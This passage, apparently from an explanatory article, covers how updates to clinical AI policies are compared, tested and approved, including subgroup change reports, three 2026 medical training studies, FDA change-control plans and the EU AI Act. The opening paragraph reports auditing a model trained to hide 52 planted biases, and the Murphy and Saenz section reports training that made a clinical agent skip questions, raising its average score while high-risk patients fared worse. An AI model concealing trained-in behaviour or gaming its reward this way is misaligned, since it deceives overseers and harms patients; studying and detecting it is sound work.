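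Changes may also appear in a model's probabilities before they appear in its answers. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that runs the versions of a model from before and after training over ordinary text and records which words or word fragments training has made relatively more likely at each point. The method then lists those that come up most often. The researchers tested it on a model with 52 planted biases that had also been trained to hide them. The list included "chocolate", and one of the biases was to add chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong. The method found words related to about a third of the biases. A word only suggests where to look, since "chocolate" alone doesn't show what the model does with it.

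### When the totals agree

A summary can hide a change even when every number in it is correct. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads*, studied this in a simulated hotel. The starting policy charged one fixed price, and automatic editors tried to make it behave more like a benchmark policy that followed a fixed set of pricing rules. The editors received only summaries of how the two policies' prices differed across 12 combinations of time, rooms left and market conditions, not the benchmark's price in any particular situation. The study involved no human experts.

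The researchers then ran each edited policy on 5,000 new simulated booking periods. To compare the mix of prices, they took the absolute difference in the share of booking decisions at each price and added up these differences. The result is 0 if the mixes are identical and 2 if they have no prices in common.

| Policy | Distance from the benchmark's price mix | Revenue per available room |
|---|---|---|
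| Benchmark | 0 | 108.7 |
| Starting policy | 1.153 | 102.8 |
| Edited by a language model | 0.266 | 108.5 |
| Edited by tree search | 0.214 | 98.9 |
| Edited by a longer guided search | 0.074 | 99.7 |

Both searches matched the benchmark's prices more closely than the language model did, but they earned less than the policy they were meant to repair. A policy can charge each price as often as the benchmark does but at the wrong times. If the benchmark charges $100 on weekdays and $200 at weekends, a policy that charges $200 on Mondays and Tuesdays and $100 on other days has a distance of 0 from the benchmark.

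Comparisons within smaller groups of situations gave conflicting results. When Zhu and Chang compared policies within each of the 12 combinations, using situations that the benchmark had reached, tree search again looked much closer to the benchmark than the language model did, at 0.328 against 1.197. When they compared the price mix within each booking period, the language model came out ahead. The searches' failure was obvious only when they ran the policies and measured revenue.

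Real emergency-department records show a similar problem. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, updated a model that predicts hospital admission by adding laboratory results, which only some patients had three hours after arrival. The model always flagged the 20% of visits with the highest scores. With the update, it flagged more of the patients who were later admitted, but only 4.2% of the admitted patients without laboratory results, compared with 18.8% after ordinary retraining on the old data. At a second hospital, the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%.

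Patients with test results had displaced patients without them on the list. Setting separate thresholds for the two groups reversed most or all of the loss with almost no downside, but a hospital would have to notice the problem first.

### A change report for the emergency department

The hypothetical hospital can look for such shifts by running its old and new policies on the records of 1,000 past chest-pain patients. It should compare probabilities instead of single recommendations drawn at random, because a policy that chooses admission, observation and discharge with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 would give different recommendations for the same patient 62% of the time if run twice. Adding up the admission probabilities within each group of patients gives the expected number of admissions in that group.

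| Patient group | Patients | Old policy: admissions | New policy: admissions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 45 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 50 (25%) | +30 |
| Men over 65 | 300 | 120 (40%) | 90 (30%) | −30 |
| Everyone else | 500 | 60 (12%) | 60 (12%) | 0 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) | 0 |

The overall admission rate is still 20%, so checking only the total would miss the change. The report should also show which decisions replaced the lost admissions. Suppose that 24 of the 30 admissions lost among older men became observations and 6 became discharges. The six discharges deserve the most attention, because a wrong discharge can be fatal. The hospital can look up what later happened to the men whose probability of discharge rose most.

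The pattern also suggests a cause, because physician D admits more young women and fewer older men than the others do. If retraining without D's labels removes both shifts, the policy probably learned them from D. The physicians can then decide whether D is right about these patients before they approve the update.

The result depends on how the hospital groups its patients. If it had grouped them by arrival time, the two shifts might have cancelled out in every row. Software can search for useful groups by fitting short rules to the cases where two models disagree, as *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) proposes. A search through many groups will turn up some that look unusual by chance, so the hospital should check any groups it finds against new records.

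### What a convincing description can miss

A clear, accurate description can still leave out the most important change. One model in Kempf and colleagues' tests had been further trained to assume that its user was a woman. Both methods correctly reported that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed, but they missed the assumption, which could show up in answers to few of the 1,000 prompts. Pope and colleagues likewise warn that their method may miss rare failures and depends on the choice of prompts.

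This is a good reason not to treat a list of differences as proof that nothing else changed. The hospital's problem is easier in one respect, because its policy has only three possible recommendations. Software can count every changed recommendation without describing the change, and the comparison needs no new labels from physicians, so the hospital can use all its records instead of a sample.

Using all the records matters most for rare conditions. If 1 in 1,000 chest-pain patients has a torn aorta, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. If the updated policy discharged most of these patients, the change would be almost invisible under "everyone else", so the report should have a separate row for each dangerous condition. It should also list the patients with the largest changes, even if they fit no pattern.

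Checking only the patients about whom the old policy was unsure would save work but could miss serious errors. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six pairs of older and newer language models. The older model's low confidence didn't fully explain which questions the newer model got wrong after the older one had answered them correctly, and no other single signal predicted these errors across all tasks.

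Even a complete comparison on past records covers only situations that have already occurred. Only a simulation or a trial could show how the policy would perform if following its own recommendations filled the observation unit.

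## How are updates tested and approved in medicine?

Comparing old and new recommendations shows what an update changed, but not whether patients will do better. Evidence on that can come from patients' outcomes, physicians' ratings or automated graders, and its strength varies widely by source. Three medical studies from 2026 used different combinations of these sources.

### Training on physicians' criteria

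In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer health questions. They took 7,034 medical questions, each with two answers, from public collections of chatbot comparisons and had three physicians say which answer was better. The physicians were unanimous in 55.2% of cases and split two to one in the rest, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. The physicians agreed with the chatbot users who had originally judged the answers in 60% to 64% of cases, not much less often than they agreed with each other.

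The majority vote decided which answer counted as better. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, then drafted a rubric for each case, a list of 7 to 20 criteria that a good answer should meet. One physician suggested corrections and a second checked them, repeating this until both accepted the rubric. They accepted 75.3% of the rubrics after one round, 15.4% after two and the remaining 9.3% after three. The project took 111 physicians 632 hours and cost about $15,000. That is about 5.4 minutes per case for three labels and at least two reviews of the rubric, so the physicians probably didn't examine most rubrics very closely.

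During training, the model writes several answers to each question, a second language model checks which criteria each answer meets, and the higher-scoring answers become more likely. The table shows the effect on a model with 4 billion parameters. HealthBench Hard is the difficult part of HealthBench, and the last two columns come from another medical benchmark, LLMEval-Med.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench | Safety and ethics | Reasoning |
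|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.2% | 40.6% | 66.1% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2% | 46.9% | 85.3% | 39.2% |
| Drafts edited by physicians | 22.9% | 51.0% | 81.7% | 46.1% |
| Criteria based on general principles | 24.4% | 51.1% | 80.7% | 42.2% |
| General principles and more questions | 27.2% | 52.9% | 87.2% | 44.7% |

The physicians' edits added only 1.7 points on HealthBench Hard, and the safety score was 3.6 points lower with them than without. The table measures only the value of the physicians' editing, not their whole contribution, because GPT-5.1 wrote its drafts after seeing which answer they preferred. Lyu and colleagues didn't train a model on rubrics written without that information. In the 44.8% of cases where the physicians disagreed, the draft started from the majority's choice, so the dissenter's reasons would reach the rubric only if GPT-5.1 or a reviewer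 happened to include them.

The last two rows use a method that doesn't require physicians to review each question. The researchers and physicians condensed the rubrics into 119 principles, such as avoiding a definite diagnosis when the patient needs a physical examination. GPT-5.1 picks the principles that apply to a question and turns them into criteria. The researchers added 16,872 questions this way.

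All of these scores come from automated graders. The model that graded answers during training agreed with HealthBench's standard grader on 87.6% of criteria, so a policy that learned to exploit the training grader's mistakes might also score well with the standard one. A more independent test would have physicians compare the trained model's answers with the old ones.

### A treatment reward from discharge summaries

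Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Intensive-care teams treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that chooses one of five levels of each treatment every four hours. A reward based only on survival would be the same for a patient who recovers fully and one who needs permanent dialysis. They therefore tried to learn a finer reward from discharge summaries, which clinicians write at the end of a hospital stay.

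A language model read the summaries and scored the course of each illness from 1 to 5. Patients who died got 1 or 2, and survivors got 3 to 5 depending on how well they recovered. Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries on the same scale. The model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another, with a weighted kappa of 0.910 against 0.917 (1 is perfect agreement). This is good evidence that the model applied the scale as intended, but not that the scale is right. For example, the instructions rank a sudden death below a death after a long decline, which is a value judgement.

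The researchers then paired patients with different scores and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to their total rewards over a period of up to 72 hours. Each pair counts in proportion to

(difference in scores) × relevance₁ × relevance₂

where relevance is the language model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how informative a summary is about sepsis treatment. A pair with scores of 5 and 2 and relevance of 0.9 and 0.8 has a weight of 2.16. A pair with scores of 5 and 4 and relevance of 0.9 and 0.3 has a weight of 0.27, so it counts an eighth as much. No physician compared two treatments for the same patient. The preferences are between different patients' illnesses, and the reward model has to infer which doses helped.

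Tan and colleagues tested the policy offline, on stored records. The dataset covered 25,370 intensive-care stays at a US hospital, and they held a fifth of it out of training. For each held-out patient, they measured how far the clinicians' doses were from the policy's. If a clinician gave fluids two levels above the recommendation and vasopressors one level above, the distance was √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2. They then checked whether patients with a larger average distance had worse outcomes, after adjusting for age, initial severity and several other factors.

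An increase of one standard deviation in distance was associated with 0.84 fewer days alive and free of organ support in the first week. This association was stronger than for policies trained on rewards based on survival or standard measures of illness. The odds of death were also about 1.6 times as high, but the increase was nearly the same for the policy trained on survival alone. Among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, where the researchers retrained the policies, the associations were weaker, but the policies ranked in the same order.

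These are real patients' outcomes, but they don't show that following the policy would have helped. Clinicians give more drugs to patients who look sicker, sometimes for reasons the records don't capture. The policy recommends minimal treatment for milder cases, so patients who were treated heavily may have received far more than it recommends and also been more likely to do badly. Part of the result also follows from the definitions, because a day on vasopressors can't count as a day free of organ support.

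Tan and colleagues say their results are associations, not causal effects. They also checked a policy that chose doses at random, and its associations with outcomes were weak or inconsistent. A policy that always recommended low doses would be a better comparison, because it would show how much of the result comes from recommending less treatment alone.

### When the average rises and care gets worse

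Training can also raise a policy's average score by making it less careful. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a small medical language model on simulated patients. The model starts with an incomplete case, requests one finding at a time, and then chooses an action. Its score is the value of that action for the patient's true condition, minus 0.03 for each request. Because they wrote the simulation, Murphy and Saenz could calculate the best possible procedure exactly.

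One simulated patient with abdominal pain needed emergency treatment. The best procedure was to ask four questions before starting treatment, which scored 0.83. After training on the final score alone, the model most often asked one question and admitted the patient, which scored 0.17.

The table gives results for two tasks, diagnosing acute pain and deciding whether to refill a prescription. In the refill task, the model had first learned to imitate careful examples.

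| Task and training | Average score | High-risk patients' score | Questions per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: before training | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Diagnosis: final score only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Diagnosis: credit for useful questions | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |
| Refills: after imitation | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Refills: final score only | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
| Refills: credit for useful questions | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

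Training on the final score alone raised the average in both tasks but lowered the score for high-risk patients. Only 2 of the 60 test patients in the diagnosis task were at high risk, so their drop of 0.062 lowered the average by just 0.002. Two patients are too few to establish the size of the drop, as Murphy and Saenz acknowledge. The refill results cover seven high-risk patients but come from a single training run of each method.

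The rows with credit for useful questions use a different training reward:

value of the action − 0.03 × questions + λ × reduction in uncertainty

The last term measures how much the answers narrowed down the patient's condition, and λ sets its weight. In a third task, on dosing, a useful question reduced uncertainty by about 0.33, so λ had to be at least 0.03/0.33, or about 0.09, for the credit to offset the 0.03 penalty for asking. With λ = 0.1, the model asked an average of 2.7 questions, close to the best procedure's 2.8. With λ = 0.2, it asked 4.1 and its average score fell.

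Murphy and Saenz conclude that reinforcement learning can improve, preserve or degrade a clinical procedure, depending on the task, the starting model and the reward. Rewarding the model for useful questions helped with diagnosis, but the model still became less careful with refills. A hospital that tests only a policy's final recommendations could miss such a change, so it should also check what information the policy gathered first.

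The three studies rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Study | Where the training signal came from | What the researchers tested the result against |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Physicians' preferences and edited rubrics, applied by a language model | Automated graders |
| Tan and colleagues | A language model's scores of clinicians' notes | Past patients' outcomes, as associations |
| Murphy and Saenz | A formula | The same formula without the extra credit, on simulated patients |

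Physicians' ratings helped train the models in the first study and check the language model's scores in the second. None of the studies reports that physicians rated the finished policy's decisions, and none used the policy to treat patients.

### Approving changes in advance in the United States

If a change could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer normally has to apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A law passed in December 2022 lets the agency instead authorise planned changes in advance, based on a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts such a plan should contain for devices that use AI. The agency reissued this guidance in August 2025, and the FDA's 2025 summary describes the same three parts.

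1. The description of modifications lists each planned change. The changes should be few and specific enough to test. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to make them, whether software will make them automatically, and whether they will be the same at every site.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It sets the pass marks before any retraining takes place.
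3. The impact assessment describes the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

Under the plan, the manufacturer doesn't have to submit a new application for each change, but it still has to test the change and to produce and keep the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA. It should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original, which helps to catch small losses in performance that add up over several updates. If a version fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it has to record the result and not release the change.

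Several of the FDA's questions apply to noisy expert feedback. When clinicians' judgements serve as the reference standard (the answers the device should match), the FDA asks how many clinicians took part, what their qualifications were, what information they saw and how the manufacturer settled disagreements. It also asks whether any of this process was automated, so a developer who used a language model as a grader would have to disclose and justify it. The FDA also asks whether errors in the reference standard are independent of the device's errors. They probably aren't if the same physicians supply both the training labels and the test answers.

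A change falls outside the plan if the plan doesn't list it, or if the manufacturer doesn't follow the protocol when making it. In either case, a significant change will probably need a new application. The FDA gives a hypothetical example of software that recommends ventilator settings. The software's plan allows retraining for a patient group on which the manufacturer previously had too little data. The manufacturer retrains the software but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so it needs a new application even though the plan listed the change.

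An unexpected improvement can also fall outside the plan. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor and finds that it can now predict when a patient will become unstable, whereas the old version could only detect instability after it began. The manufacturer can't advertise the new ability under the existing plan because the plan doesn't include methods for testing predictions.

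The guidance isn't binding, but if a manufacturer departs from an authorised plan, the FDA would generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, and could seize it or seek a court order. Changing the plan usually requires a new application.

### Planned changes under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the law's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), explains the term. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

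Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after release isn't substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives the same rule. This exception is similar to the FDA's change control plan, but the Act contains much less detail about what the provider has to write down.

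Medical devices are still subject to this part of the Act after the July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which still lists the EU's medical device laws among those that apply alongside the Act. An AI system covered by those laws is generally high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside conformity assessment. The amendment lets the European Commission limit particular AI Act duties where device law already gives equal protection. Its recitals describe changes to Article 43(3), which covers how such products are assessed, but not to the exception for planned changes in Article 43(4).

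*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, which include emergency patient triage. A hospital whose policy might count as triage should therefore check which date applies. If both categories cover a system, the provider follows the assessment procedure in device law.

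Until the new duties apply, device law still governs changes to medical software. There may also be a gap in who can assess high-risk AI. The amendment lets certain bodies that already assess medical devices do this, but only for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for medical devices begin, so these bodies will need a separate designation under the AI Act to continue.

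CERRE's paper, written shortly before the amendment's adoption, identifies several problems that official guidance still has to settle. One is routine retraining on new data of the same kind, which can change how well a system works for different groups. Another is a change in settings. If a hospital lowers a threshold using controls that the vendor supplied, the risks may change even though the model hasn't. CERRE recommends general criteria, supported by lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial. (Companies including Apple and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, and they have an interest in clear and light rules.)

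Updates are hardest to assess when one system's output feeds others. In CERRE's example, one system estimates a patient's risk before surgery, a second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthesia, and a third uses it to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider releases an update, covered by its change plan, that makes the estimates more accurate for older patients. The other two systems now receive estimates that differ from those they were tested on, and the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. It may be that no single change is substantial, and it isn't clear who should test the systems together.

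### Monthly retraining on overrides

Suppose the hospital wants to retrain its emergency-department policy every month on physicians' overrides. Suppose also that it takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, and that the policy counts as a medical device needing outside review under both sets of rules. (US law excludes some software from its definition of a device, so the hospital would have to check.) The hospital could specify much of the update before the first retraining.

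| Part of the update | What the hospital could specify | What it couldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Which to collect, how to sort them by reason, and how much weight one physician can have | Which recommendations physicians will override |
| Retraining | The training method, the reference policy and the penalty on change | Which recommendations will change |
| Testing | The test patients, and a pass mark for each important group | Harms that nobody thought to measure |
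| Reference standard | Who decides the right answer, and from what information | Future treatment guidelines |
| Release | Who approves it, whom to tell, and when to restore the old version | How physicians will respond to the new advice |

A routine monthly update could comply with both regimes. The hospital collects the overrides, removes those that only reflect a shortage of beds, retrains the policy and runs the tests. If the policy passes, physicians approve its release. In the United States, this would follow the plan, so the hospital would document the update without applying again. In the EU, the update would count as a change determined in advance if its effects stayed within the limits of the original risk assessment.

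Monthly updates may still be too frequent. With 1,000 chest-pain patients a month and an override rate of 15%, the hospital would get 150 overrides each month, or 30 per physician if all five worked equally. It would see about one patient with a torn aorta in that time. It also wouldn't know the 30-day outcomes of patients seen at the end of June until the end of July. The FDA allows plans in which retraining starts once a set amount of data has been collected, so the hospital could wait for 1,000 usable overrides, which would take at least six or seven months.

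The hospital would also need a separate set of test patients. The FDA recommends that test data be independent of the training data and generally come from other sites, so physicians at other hospitals could label the cases. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will avoid learning too much about a test set it reuses. With monthly updates, the hospital would test on the same patients twelve times a year unless it kept adding new ones.

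An update might shift admissions from older men to younger women without changing the overall rate, as in the hospital's change report. If the plan has pass marks only for overall accuracy, the update could pass. The FDA asks about high-risk groups when it reviews the plan in order to catch this kind of omission. Under the AI Act, a large change in how the system treats different groups might affect compliance and therefore count as substantial, but there is no clear threshold. The hospital could avoid much of the uncertainty by setting limits for each group in advance and sending any larger shift for further review.

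Some updates would go beyond routine retraining. Physicians might start sending patients home with a heart monitor, an option the policy doesn't offer. Adding it as a fourth recommendation would introduce risks the original tests didn't cover. Extending the policy from adults to children would change its intended use. Neither change would fit a plan for retraining the existing policy, even if hundreds of overrides supported making the change.

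A new treatment guideline is a harder case. Suppose that in June the department adopts a guideline that makes discharge safe for some patients whom physicians used to observe. The June overrides will favour discharge for these patients, but the test answers still follow the old guideline, so a policy that learns the new practice may fail the test. If the hospital replaces the test answers, it changes the reference standard, as the manufacturer did in the FDA's ventilator example, and will probably need a new application.

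The hospital could try to prepare for this by defining the reference standard as a process. For example, the plan could require three outside specialists to relabel the test patients whenever the national guideline changes. The FDA asks how data will stay relevant as clinical practice changes, so it might accept such a rule. But it would have to judge the process without knowing what the next guideline will recommend. The hospital should discuss the rule with the agency before applying.
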